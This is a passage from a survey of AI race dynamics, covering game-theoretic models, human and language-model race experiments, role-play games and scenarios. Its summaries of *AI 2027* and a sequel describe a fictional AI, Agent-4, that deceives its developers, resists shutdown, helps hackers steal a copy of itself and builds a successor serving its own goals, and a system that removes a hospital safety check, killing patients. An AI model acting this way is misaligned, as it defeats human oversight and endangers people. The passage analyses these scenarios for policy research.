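Removing the contest first lowers the disaster probability from 75% to 12%. That is 63 of the 69 percentage points between the race and the common rule, so the contest seems to account for 91% of the gap. But if each laboratory first learns to count all the harm it adds, the probability falls to 33%, and removing the contest then closes only 39% of the 69-point gap. The contest's average share over the two orders is 65%.

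The answers differ because the pressures multiply each other. A laboratory that ignores its rivals' losses accepts three times as much hazard for the same private gain. For each month saved, the contest gives a laboratory a gain of 2.5%, for which it will accept up to 7.5% of added hazard if it counts a third of the harm, but only 2.5% if it counts all of it. Asking which pressure causes the race is a bit like asking whether a rectangle's area comes from its length or its width. The average is a reasonable convention, but a regulator who can remove only one pressure needs the figure for removing that one first.

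Gan repeats the exercise with a 25% disaster probability at full speed. In this case, removing the contest first closes 69% of the gap, and the contest's average share falls to 44%, so sharing the hazard matters more on average than the contest. The share falls because Gan still assumes that the laboratories put 50% of their computing power into research. A smaller danger gives them less reason to slow down, so a weaker contest is enough to explain the same speed. The lower share therefore doesn't mean that a safer technology makes a prize less tempting.

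### More laboratories, shared findings and safety rules

With the strength of the contest held fixed, two laboratories put 11% of their computing power into research, three put in 50%, and four put in 95%, the most the model allows. The probability of disaster rises from 53% with two laboratories to 75% with three and 81% with four. Each extra laboratory gives the others another rival to take the prize from, and makes each laboratory's own losses a smaller part of the harm it does.

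These figures assume that the number of laboratories does not change the hazard at a given research share. If each new laboratory instead brings its own hazard, laboratories may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan tries, up to five laboratories. Each new laboratory in Gan's model also brings its own computing power, whereas Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed pool among more firms.

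In this model, publishing every capability finding immediately would work as well as the common rule. No laboratory could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Each laboratory would also face the whole hazard its research creates, because that research would advance everybody's systems. Publication here shares the technology itself, whereas disclosure in the one-shot models reveals only that a rival is close. Gan acknowledges that real publication would be less effective, because laboratories could delay it or keep some work private, and foreign rivals could read what they published.

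A compulsory safety share does much less. If every laboratory must spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, safety knowledge grows about 60% faster. If research stayed at 50%, the model's disaster probability would fall to about 46%. But the laboratories respond by raising research to 75%, so the probability falls only to 53.6%. Adding a common rule on speed to the same safety share would lower it to 4.1%. The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 provides for safety audits but no speed limit, so it would not slow the race in the model.

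The response to the safety rule also exposes a weakness in the model. A laboratory that spends 75% on research and 25% on safety has nothing left for its customers. This carries no penalty in Gan's model, because payoffs leave out the income laboratories earn during the takeoff period. Real companies need that income to pay for computing power, so they would probably increase research less.

Restraint by one laboratory also does little to reduce the risk. If only one laboratory cuts its research to the common rule's 0.06% share, the other two reduce theirs from 50% to 35%. With one competitor almost out of the contest, each of them has about an even chance of winning the prize, and a month's head start adds a little less to its expected payoff than before. The probability of disaster falls to 57%, a drop 27% as large as the common rule would achieve. If one laboratory instead cuts research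 to 10%, the probability is 68%, compared with 52% if all three do so.

Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge to go slowly would not hold, because each laboratory would gain by breaking it. This follows from Gan's assumption that laboratories choose a research share once and keep it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to a breach. Gan's figures therefore apply better to a race in which rivals can't respond in time.

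### Where the numbers come from

The main inputs (an 18-month takeoff period, a 75% probability of disaster and three laboratories) come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which offers them "for the sake of example". In the same example, it supposes that regulation based on safety cases, with outside assessors and a cap on risk, could lower the probability to about 40%. Gan treats this reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period and uses it to work out how productive safety research is. The AI Futures Project was judging a whole system of regulation, so the link to a pause is Gan's assumption.

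Gan also assumes that racing takes 50% of computing power, and compares this with reports that OpenAI spent about three-quarters of its computing budget on research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025. Anthropic's accounts imply that at least 73% of its spending on computing in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers, though that includes free users and internal work. The 50% share is therefore plausible, and the attribution doesn't depend much on it, since removing the contest first still closes 90% to 92% of the gap if the share is 25% or 75%.

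Nobody has measured the strength of the contest, so Gan chooses the strength that makes laboratories race at the assumed 50%, after allowing for impatience and shared hazard. In the main scenario, those two justify accepting only 0.75% of added hazard per month saved, and the rest of the 8.3% is attributed to the contest. Its large share is therefore partly a result of the method. The speed of the race also depends heavily on this fitted strength. If the contest were half as strong, laboratories would put 8% into research and the disaster probability would be 49%, compared with 95% and 81% if it were twice as strong.

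When the disaster probability at full speed is below about 11.8%, no contest strength fits, because the danger is too small to keep the laboratories from doing more than 50% research even without a prize. The contest's share of the gap (when removed first) shrinks from 69% at a probability of 25% to 35% at 15%, and to nothing at the limit. Surveys that Gan cites put AI researchers' median estimates at 5% to 10%. Gan reasonably argues that the figure for a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these overall estimates, but the 65% would not apply for anyone who accepted the lower figures.

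The fit also fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months. The same 75% risk is then spread over fewer months, so each month spent with a dangerous system adds more risk, and hurrying avoids more of it. At nine months, a laboratory whose rivals chose 50% research would do better either by almost stopping or by going as fast as possible. Laboratories still race when takeoff is short. If the contest keeps its original strength, those facing a takeoff period of nine or 12 months race at the 95% maximum, and the contest's average share stays at about 65%. But the forecasts that Gan cites have medians of nine to 18 months, so the 50% racing speed cannot be an equilibrium in part of the range that forecasters consider likely.

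The 65% therefore describes one scenario and isn't a measurement of the AI industry. The qualitative result that a common rule does more than one laboratory's restraint is more reliable, since each laboratory ignores its rivals' losses whatever the exact numbers. But that result holds only if delay is useful. If safety knowledge did not grow at all, waiting would only prolong exposure, and laboratories would not slow down either in a race or under a common rule. If safety research is instead more productive than Gan assumes, laboratories speed up and lose about a quarter to a third of the benefit.

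It is not known how productive safety research will be, and Gan's companion paper *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) considers what a regulator could promise despite this uncertainty. The regulator could guarantee limits on both monthly risk and delay only if it were sure that safety research would be productive enough to bring the risk down before the deadline.

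## Experiments with people and language models

The models described so far depend on an assumption about how developers choose, either by working out their best reply or by copying whoever earns more. Researchers can instead give players a similar choice and record what they do. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han did this online in 2024 and 2025, and reported the results in July 2026 in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. A month later, Phu-Hoa Pham and colleagues reported in *Humans Are More Diverse* how language models played the same race. Fernández Domingos and Han also co-authored that paper, so the two studies are not independent.

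### How the race worked

Each participant represented a technology company racing against one other company, which was played by a stranger from the same recruitment website. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe without knowing the other's choice. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Both players then saw the two moves and each company's progress, earnings and accumulated risk. The race lasted at least five rounds and had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and each later one, for an average of nine rounds.

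Earnings in each round matched those of the repeated race model: each player earned 1 unit if both played Safe and 2 if both played Unsafe, and otherwise the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Whoever had gone furthest at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the maximum risk (10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. With a maximum risk of 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in a third of the rounds had a 20% chance of a setback.

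### What the payoffs reward

Suppose the rival always plays Safe. Over nine rounds, a participant who always plays Unsafe earns 9 × 2.4 = 21.6 and wins the prize, for a total of 121.6. At the maximum risk of 60%, the participant keeps this total 40% of the time, so the expected payoff is 48.6. A participant who always plays Safe earns 9 from the rounds and half the prize, for a total of 59 with no risk.

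If the rival always plays Unsafe, a participant who does the same earns 18 from the rounds plus half the prize, for a total of 68, or 27.2 after allowing for the risk. A participant who always plays Safe loses the race and gets 9 × 0.6 = 5.4. Each of the two strategies is therefore the best reply to itself, so the choice between them is a stag hunt.

| Own strategy | Rival's strategy | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
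|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Always Safe | Always Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |

The race is also a stag hunt at 90%, but a much easier one. If these were the only two strategies, a participant at 60% should play Safe only if at least 68% confident that the rival will too, while at 90% a confidence of 3% is enough. At 10%, a participant earns more by playing Unsafe, whatever the rival does, and two Unsafe players earn slightly more than two Safe ones, so there is no dilemma.

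Participants could also change their move from round to round. Someone who plays Unsafe once and Safe after that beats an always-Safe rival by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60%, this strategy earns 110.4 with only a 6.7% chance of losing it, for an expected payoff of about 103. Fernández Domingos and Han show that, once players can open with Unsafe and then copy their rival, always playing Safe is not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels.

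At 90%, the only equilibrium among the four strategies they compare is to open with Safe and then copy the rival. Against a rival who always plays Unsafe, a participant using this strategy loses the race by half a step but keeps 16.6 for certain. A participant who played Unsafe throughout would expect only 6.8. Deliberately coming second can therefore be the better choice, though not in a race where the winner's disaster would harm everyone.

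### The planned tests

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their predictions before collecting any data. They expected participants to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected people's attitudes to risk to predict how often they played Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction.

From the second round on, participants played Unsafe about 56% of the time at both risk levels. With 105 people in one group and 136 in the other, the true rates are unlikely to differ by more than about ten percentage points. The similarity is surprising because the payoffs differ so much. In the 90% group, a winner who played Unsafe at the average rate had about an even chance of losing everything. The evolutionary model, at its main setting, predicts 98% Unsafe play at a maximum risk of 60% and 2% at 90%.

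The experimenters measured attitudes to risk by having each participant choose one of six gambles before the race. The safest paid 28 units for certain, and the riskiest paid either 2 or 70 with equal probability. Participants who chose riskier gambles did not play Unsafe more often.

After seeing these results, Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group, which played Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference from the other groups is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not in regressions that adjust for age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk and allow for the link between paired players. The groups also took part at different times and came from different places. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The experiment therefore gives only modest evidence that people responded to the level of risk.

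### Copying a rival

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, using analyses they had not planned. Such searches can turn up patterns that arose by chance, so the results need to be confirmed with new data.

A logistic regression estimated how much each feature of the race multiplies the odds that a participant plays Unsafe. In its fullest version, the rival's choice of Unsafe in the previous round has a coefficient of 0.607, so it multiplies the odds by about 1.8 (e^0.607) when the participant had just played Safe and the two companies were about level. That would raise an even chance of playing Unsafe to 65%. If the participant had just played Unsafe, the multiplier is about 2.7.

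The association is positive and statistically significant in all four versions of this regression that include it. It is weaker in the type of model that Fernández Domingos and Han originally planned to use, where the coefficient is 0.282 and *p* is 0.057, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. That model gives each pair of players its own baseline, which may account for some of the copying. If two players keep answering Unsafe with Unsafe, the model can attribute this to the pair's general inclination to play Unsafe.

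### Falling behind

The evidence is weaker for the different claim in the paper's title. In the fullest regression, each step a participant is ahead lowers the odds of playing Unsafe by about a quarter (coefficient −0.296). But this applies only after a round in which both played Safe, and it barely reaches statistical significance (*p* = 0.048). If the regression leaves out the participant's first move, the coefficient is −0.238 and *p* rises to 0.113.

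After a participant's own Unsafe move, an interaction term of 0.466 reverses the sign. Adding up the coefficients gives these estimates:

| Moves in the previous round | Odds of Unsafe if one step ahead, relative to being level |
|---|---|
| Both Safe | 0.74 |
| Own Safe, rival's Unsafe | 0.92 |
| Own Unsafe, rival's Safe | 1.19 |
| Both Unsafe | 1.23 |

Participants who had just played Unsafe were, if anything, more likely to play it again when they were ahead. Participants chose Unsafe 58% of the time, so the row that supports the title, which covers those who had just played Safe, describes a minority of situations. In simpler regressions that estimate one effect of position for all situations, participants who were ahead also played Unsafe slightly more often, but the difference was not significant. The association with the rival's last move, by contrast, has the same sign whether the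 participant had just played Safe or Unsafe.

These data could still hide a tendency for the same person to take more risks when behind, because playing Unsafe moves a participant forward, so people who are inclined to play Unsafe tend to be ahead. Adjusting for the first move makes the estimated effect of being ahead more negative, which fits this explanation. An experimenter could test it by giving a randomly chosen player a head start.

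Theory gives reasons to expect players who are behind to take risks. *Hail Mary Pass* (2023) models contests in which progress is partly random. In the model, a follower who has not yet dropped out takes the risky option, however low its return, to try to catch up. Unsafe is a different kind of gamble in the experiment because it always moves a player forward exactly 1.5 steps, so a follower can close the gap only in rounds when the leader plays Safe.

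The rules also give followers a reason to play Unsafe that doesn't depend on fear of falling behind. Playing Unsafe earns 1.4 units more per round whatever the rival does, and a player who loses the race never faces a setback. A participant who had given up on the prize would therefore do best to play Unsafe in every remaining round.

That fear may also partly explain the copying, since a participant who stays Safe while the rival plays Unsafe loses half a step. A regression on moves cannot separate this motive from retaliation or simple imitation. The distinction would matter to a regulator. If developers mainly respond to rivals' moves, one developer's visible precautions might encourage another's. But if they mainly respond to their position in the race, one that has fallen behind may keep cutting corners even when the leader is careful.

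Fernández Domingos and Han suggest that policy should focus on reducing competitive pressure. Their experiment could not test this, because every participant had one rival and the same prize. A group with no rival, or with a smaller prize, would show whether competition itself leads people to play Unsafe.

The experiment also leaves out harm to others, since only the player who suffered a setback lost money. People might be more careful if their rival could lose money too, or less careful if they thought the rival would cause the disaster anyway. The participants were individuals, 28 years old on average, playing for a few pounds, with no employees, investors or regulators to answer to.

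### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues tested seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in two-player races. Each model played against a copy of itself. Before every move it received a written account of the race so far, and a separate program kept the score. The table shows how often five of the models played Unsafe, with the human figures from the second round onwards:

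| Player | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The other two models were more cautious on average. Over the first five rounds, Claude Sonnet 5 played Unsafe 22% of the time and Claude Opus 5 33%. Opus 5 played Unsafe in nearly every decision at 10% risk but almost never at high risk. That is the best policy for a player who expects the rival to make the same choice, because two always-Unsafe players earn more than two always-Safe ones only when the maximum risk is below about 13%. Copies of the same model usually do make the same choice, so they have less of the assurance problem that two strangers face in a stag hunt. Opus 5's caution against a copy of itself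 is therefore weak evidence of how it would play against a different model or a person.

Similar averages can also hide differences in how players react to a rival. GPT-5.4-nano played Unsafe 54% of the time in the first five rounds, close to the human figure of 56%, but it hardly seemed to react to its rival. Pham and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict each player's next move from five facts about the race. The rival's last move accounted for 48% of the predictive weight for people and only 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. These shares are rough because the predictions for both were only slightly better than chance.

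People also played in more varied ways than the models did. Pham and colleagues sorted 760 records of the first five rounds into 11 common patterns, leaving out about an eighth that fitted none. The human records included all 11 patterns, while Opus 5's fell into two and 95% of GPT-5-nano's fell into three. A simulation based on one model could therefore miss unusual players. That may be worse than getting the average slightly wrong, because a single reckless developer can cause a disaster.

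Only GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano played in larger races. With three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. Neither rate rose steadily with the number of players, although one might expect that from race models in which each extra rival reduces safety. But adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, so these races do not isolate the effect of competition.

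In these larger races, GPT-5-nano seemed to behave as the title of the human study suggests. It played Unsafe 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last. When the instructions said its company's executive was very willing to take risks, the order reversed, to 63% when leading and 50% when last. Pham and colleagues suspect this reflects the problem described above, that frequent Unsafe play puts a company in the lead.

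The description of the executive affected play much more than position did. Among the models tested this way, moving from the most cautious to the boldest of six descriptions raised Unsafe play by 51 to 98 percentage points. In people, measured taste for risk was almost unrelated to Unsafe play. A model told to act as a bold chief executive will probably make bold moves, but those moves reflect the instruction more than anything about chief executives.

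### Checking whether a player understands the game

A language model can return a valid move without having followed the race. The human participants had to pass a comprehension test before they could play, and 27 of the 471 recruits failed it. Pham and colleagues designed a similar check for language models, with 41 kinds of question in several wordings. They put these to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and scored 685 answers:

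| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Look up the payoff for one round | 100% |
| Recall a rule | 97.4% |
| Score a finished race | 53.3% |
| Reconstruct the current state of the race | 37.0% |
| Update the state after new moves | 22.2% |
| Calculate an expected payoff | 16.7% |

Qwen did well on questions about the rules, but it usually got wrong who was ahead, how much risk each player had built up and what the remaining rounds were worth. The choice between Safe and Unsafe depends on these, so testing only the rules would have overstated how well Qwen understood the game. Difficulty with arithmetic explains some of the errors, since overall accuracy rose from 52% without help to 76% when the question included a verified calculation.

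Qwen was not one of the seven models in the races described above. Claude Opus 5 and the other newer models may well follow the game much better, but Pham and colleagues did not give them this test. The differences between the seven could therefore reflect different strategies, different mistakes or both.

Pham and colleagues also checked whether presenting the same rules differently would change players' moves. In one test, players received a card showing what each combination of moves would bring them in the current round. Unsafe play rose from 52% to 61%, though the margins of error overlap, and average earnings hardly changed. Only 3.3% of opening moves differed, so most of the gap came later, as small differences changed the situations players faced.

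In another test, they replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q and presented the game to Qwen through eight stories. When P meant Safe, Qwen played differently under some of the stories than under an abstract description of the same game, with differences in Unsafe play of up to 34 percentage points. When Q meant Safe, none of the stories changed how often it played Unsafe. The choice of letter doesn't affect the payoffs, so a player who understood the game would have ignored it.

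Qwen also failed the comprehension questions for this version, updating the state correctly only 12.5% of the time. Pham and colleagues say they did not fully separate the effect of the letters from the effect of repeating the test, so they treat the result as evidence that wording affects the output and draw no conclusion about strategy.

### What simulated players can show about companies

Simulated players are cheap and fast, so researchers may want to use them in place of people who are hard to recruit, such as the heads of AI companies. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempts to replace human participants with language models. In the largest comparison it describes, which covered 156 experiments, models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. But, depending on the model, they also produced significant results for up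 to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people.

In the AI race, Gemini 3 Flash played Unsafe 72% of the time when the maximum risk was 60% and 54% when it was 90%. A researcher who had tested only that model might have reported that a higher private risk makes developers more careful, but the human participants showed no such difference.

Hullman and colleagues say that researchers can correct for such errors by collecting human answers to some of the same questions and statistically adjusting the simulated results. Using an accurate model is not enough, because its mistakes may be related to what is being studied. In one demonstration, labels that were correct 90% of the time still biased an estimate by about 30%. For races to general AI, there is no suitable human sample to correct against, since few people have run a leading AI company and none has finished such a race. Models'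 training data may also include descriptions of similar games, so a sensible move could come from memory.

A company's decision also involves more than one person. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026) notes that most existing tests of strategic decision-making leave out the hierarchy of roles and the unequal information that executives deal with. In a real laboratory, the staff who know that a safety test is incomplete may not be the ones who know how close a rival is. The choice between the Safe and Unsafe buttons leaves out the process of combining that information and settling any disagreement.

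Simulating a whole team does not necessarily fix this. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared language models with human experts in a wargame about a conflict between the United States and China. The models and experts agreed on about half of 21 possible actions. When a model simulated a discussion within a team, the simulated players barely interacted, and the simulations could not account for the players' backgrounds and preferences. Those models are now old, but newer ones would need to pass the same comparison before anyone relied on them.

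Simulated races do provide direct evidence about the models. A company that let a language model make such decisions would benefit from knowing that a change of wording could alter its moves. However, Pham and colleagues warn against treating how often a model plays Safe as a measure of its general safety. Hullman and colleagues also recommend simulations to find flaws in an experiment before paying people to take part. A trial run of this race might have shown, for example, that exempting the loser from risk gives followers a reason to play Unsafe other than catching up.

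## Role-play exercises and written scenarios

Participants in the experiment above could only press Safe or Unsafe. Players in a role-play can also spy on a rival, sign a treaty, poach researchers or blockade an island, and a facilitator decides what happens next. Written scenarios can include the same events, but the writers choose every side's actions.

### A turn of Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop exercise about a race to "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Its designers tried a loose version in 2017 and later added rules. They use it mainly for teaching. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) describe how the exercise runs and what they learned from it.

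Players usually form four teams: the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies, such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each team has a budget and scores for soft power, hard power and cyber power (roughly influence, military force and hacking ability). Its capacity for AI research depends on its researchers, data and chips.

A turn covers two years. After negotiating, each team chooses two policy actions, which can be almost anything. A government that uses one to win an election has only one left. Each team also divides its research effort among projects on a "technology tree", where one advance unlocks the next, and can put some of it into safety. One branch of the tree covers language and models of the world, and the other covers systems that learn by trial and error. Transformative AI is at the fourth and last level.

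Teams commit to their choices before seeing anyone else's, and can keep some choices secret. The facilitator then works out all the results at once. If China secretly tries to hack Alphabet, for example, the facilitator compares their cyber power, rolls dice and tells China privately what it has stolen. Alphabet may not find out about the theft until a Chinese company catches up.

New AI products also create "concerns", such as disinformation, which lower a score for global stability unless a team deals with them. After teams sign a treaty, the facilitator may ask each one privately whether it is complying. Cheating is harder if the teams have put effort into verification. When a team deploys transformative AI, a final roll usually determines whether the system is safe.

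### What happened in 43 games

Three of the designers ran 43 games, totalling nearly 200 hours, between September 2020 and July 2024. Five were at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI risk. The others were for existing groups, including university courses, think tanks and four AI companies, and usually had 8 to 12 players. At least 39 games included people who worked in AI development or governance, or were training to do so.

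The facilitators completed a written record for only 17 of the games. For the 2024 study, a fourth author who had not run any games gave each facilitator their own old records. The facilitators separately listed recurring patterns, and then the three of them grouped their answers together. The findings are therefore mostly recollections, with phrases like "in quite a few games" instead of counts.

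Company teams spent a lot of time telling governments how important AI safety was, but put most of their research effort into capabilities. No team wanted to pay for safety on its own. They asked governments to fund it, or left it until they were close to transformative AI and then hurried to fill the gaps. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy a chance to wait because of safety concerns, but no team took it.

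That result is striking because many players knew the risks well, but the setting may partly explain it. The session was nearly over, so a team that waited might never have deployed, and an imaginary disaster does the players no harm. Teams sometimes paused earlier, before anyone had transformative AI, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues say this often led to better outcomes. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms could also find it easier to hold back early than to pause after a long race.

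The team or alliance in second place often attacked the leader. Its players feared that the winner would impose its values on everyone, so they might start a conflict even when the leader had done careful safety work. The facilitators came to think that a promise to respect the loser's autonomy was often necessary for a good outcome. Such a promise corresponds to a lower *e* in the 2013 model. Followers in that model could only take fewer precautions, while players in the role-play could also sabotage the leader or go to war.

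Theft was also common, and it could produce several winners. Often one side led in research and the other in hacking, so the side with better hackers could steal what the other had built. When several teams reached transformative AI on the last turn, each needed its own safety roll, and one failure was enough to cause a disaster. If each system had an independent 80% chance of being safe, the risk of disaster would be 20% with one system, 36% with two and 49% with three.

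Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop transformative AI jointly, and usually at least one party cheated, for example by signing a treaty and continuing its research in secret. Some agreements were negotiated hurriedly in the last few minutes. Others suffered when a new American president was elected, especially when a Republican replaced a Democrat. Teams had the best chances when they recognised the danger early, spent years building trust and agreed on strict verification, but the ending still depended on a roll of the dice.

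### How far the designers shaped the results

The designers wrote some of these pressures into the rules. They made companies race ahead of governments unless the governments acted early, so the finding that governments fall behind is partly a result of the design. They also made AI advance faster than they expected at the time. During play, facilitators decided whether a government could nationalise a company and how safe a new system was, and they exchanged lessons between games. The share of games that ended badly is therefore weak evidence about the real probability of disaster.

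The players were mostly young, educated, affluent people from Europe and North America. They tended to portray the Chinese government as at least as careful about safety as the American one, and as working closely with Chinese companies. This is better evidence of how such players imagine China than of what China would do. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that even American players struggled to switch from playing a president from one party to playing one from the other, so the finding about elections is also uncertain.

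The players' interest in AI safety probably made treaties and safety research more prominent than they would be among real executives. It also makes the refusal to delay deployment more worrying, since one would expect them to be among the most willing to wait. A comparison with games run by unrelated designers would help, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues ask for one.

### The fork in *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027* in April 2025. *AI 2027* describes a race month by month until October 2027, then splits into two endings.

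By then the leading American company, the fictional OpenBrain, relies on Agent-4, an AI system that does research better than any human. The company's safety researchers have evidence that Agent-4 is deceiving them and has goals of its own, but they cannot prove it. The Chinese company DeepCent is about two months behind, so the United States could lose its lead if OpenBrain slows down. A whistleblower has told the press about the researchers' warning. A committee of company leaders and government officials must decide whether to restrict Agent-4 or keep using it.

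In the "race" ending, the committee keeps Agent-4 working after quick fixes that only make it look safer. Agent-4 builds a successor that serves Agent-4's goals, and AI systems eventually wipe out humanity. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee restricts Agent-4, finds proof of its deception and shuts it down. The company then builds safer systems, and the government helps it stay ahead by pooling the computing power of other American companies. This leaves a very small group of people with enormous power.

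The fork is similar to C1's first dilemma on the GoodAI map, except that the people who understand the danger don't make the decision. The slowdown succeeds partly because the government can protect the lead. If it could not, the same cautious decision might put DeepCent in front.

According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, more than a dozen role-play exercises with hundreds of people informed *AI 2027*, and the group has now run its exercise over 30 times. Players have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists. A game lasts four hours and has 8 to 14 players. Most games end with superintelligence. Cyberattacks happen in every game, China invades Taiwan in some, and a few have escalated to a world war.

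These outcomes resemble those of Intelligence Rising but don't independently confirm them. Players join the story in April 2027, after an American company has built a superhuman programmer and China has stolen a copy, so further cyberattacks are hardly surprising. The AI Futures Project starts there because it considers this the last point in the story that feels anywhere close to a robust prediction. The story forks about six months later.

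### How the predictions have held up

*AI 2027* contains many predictions that its authors could later check. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared those for 2025 with what happened. They found in February 2026 that measured progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, and a preliminary update in July raised the figure to about 75%. Most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule.

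The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming skill, was 74.5% by mid-2025, below the predicted 85%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The overall grade also depends on the method. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have given 75% in February, though Lifland and Kokotajlo consider that a worse measure.

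At 65% of the original pace, the story's rapid advance from automated programming to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. A pace of 65% is a respectable record for such specific predictions, but it concerns technology and money, and provides almost no evidence about whether a frightened committee would restrict its best system, which is the part of the story that matters most here.

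### Changing the story's assumptions

A single story cannot show which of its assumptions produced the ending, but changing a few of them and rewriting the story can help. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) makes two main changes to *AI 2027*. OpenBrain now has two strong American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each only a month behind at the start of 2027, and Agent-4 resists being shut down. The dates stay the same. A diagram after each period shows the state of the race.

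In the spring, all three companies release powerful agents because they fear losing customers and investors. A NeuroMorph system removes a safety check from hospital software, and four patients die. NeuroMorph withdraws the system and raises the share of its computing power used for safety work from 4% to 9%. But OpenBrain is pulling ahead, so NeuroMorph starts using its next model internally even though it can't rule out that the model is hiding its faults.

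By October, NeuroMorph has merged with Elaris. After another leak about Agent-4, the American government has the two remaining companies' systems test each other, then orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down. But Agent-4 has already let Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself. China uses the copy to speed up its own research and takes the lead in November. The President responds by moving most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris, which devotes 20% of its total to making AI safe and keeping it under control.

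In this story, more competition hurries the companies in the spring, but it also gives the government another advanced system to fall back on when it shuts Agent-4 down. The authors attribute most of the differences from *AI 2027* to their two main changes, but this is hard to check because they also made alignment slightly easier and the government somewhat more competent.

The Centre for Future Generations, the European think tank behind the study by Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, varied its assumptions more systematically. Its researchers reduced a list of 25 factors to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold and whether one developer is a year ahead of the rest. Of the 512 possible combinations of answers, they discarded those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and grouped the rest into about ten stories. Twenty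 experts from outside industry commented on the drafts.

*The future of AI*, a study by the Centre for Future Generations, has five scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios differ mainly in how fast AI improves and whether one developer or many control it. In *Plateau*, for example, progress slows, officials stop expecting a decisive military advantage, and talk of an arms race fades. The ending depends on one last huge training run. If the run disappoints, investors retreat and people have time to adapt. If it succeeds, rivals copy the method, and one of them publishes a powerful model whose safeguards fail within months.

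This method makes it easier to see what each future depends on, but the results depend heavily on which combinations are discarded. The researchers excluded any escalating rivalry between the United States and China before AI had sped up AI research, because they thought governments would have no reason to race. That rule alone removes 128 of the 512 combinations. It leaves out a race that starts because each government wrongly believes the other is close to a breakthrough, the danger that Rendall and colleagues describe.

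The experts changed some of the conclusions. The researchers had assumed that an arms race would end in open conflict, but after the experts objected, they added a second ending with a long, tense stand-off. The panel included Kokotajlo and Lifland, so the study is not fully independent of *AI 2027*. The researchers decided not to assign probabilities to the scenarios.

### A story about slowing down

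The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, uses a scenario to test a proposal. In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence that would have ended in 2030, and they delay superintelligence until 2040. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Kokotajlo told Axios (*First look*) that companies should disclose "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained system.

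Verification relies on computer chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that only a few companies can design or make the most advanced ones, so the two governments could send all of these chips to data centres that both sides inspect. Each side could also destroy the other's computing power if the deal collapsed. The open research removes much of the advantage of being ahead, as immediate publication did in Gan's model, which also used figures from the AI Futures Project.

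The authors say that signing the deal is a recommendation, while the events that follow are their predictions. Their scenario can therefore show how a deal might work, but not that governments would sign one. According to a secondary summary, TIMEWELL (2026), the authors estimate the chance of governments signing at 3% to 15%.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that data centres which are easy to destroy could tempt a government to strike first or to react to a false alarm. He also objects that the plan places Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia without accounting for those countries' own politics. Writing out the details made these problems easier to find, which was one of the authors' reasons for choosing a scenario. A writer at Faster, Please! goes further and argues that one absurd premise discredits an entire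 scenario. That seems too strong, since a reader can doubt that the deal will happen and still learn what inspectors would need to check.

### What the equations leave out

Role-play and stories show actions that a modeller might not think to include. None of the race models in the earlier sections lets a follower steal the leader's system, although thefts changed the course of many games and of both stories about Agent-4. A modeller could add theft as a third move.

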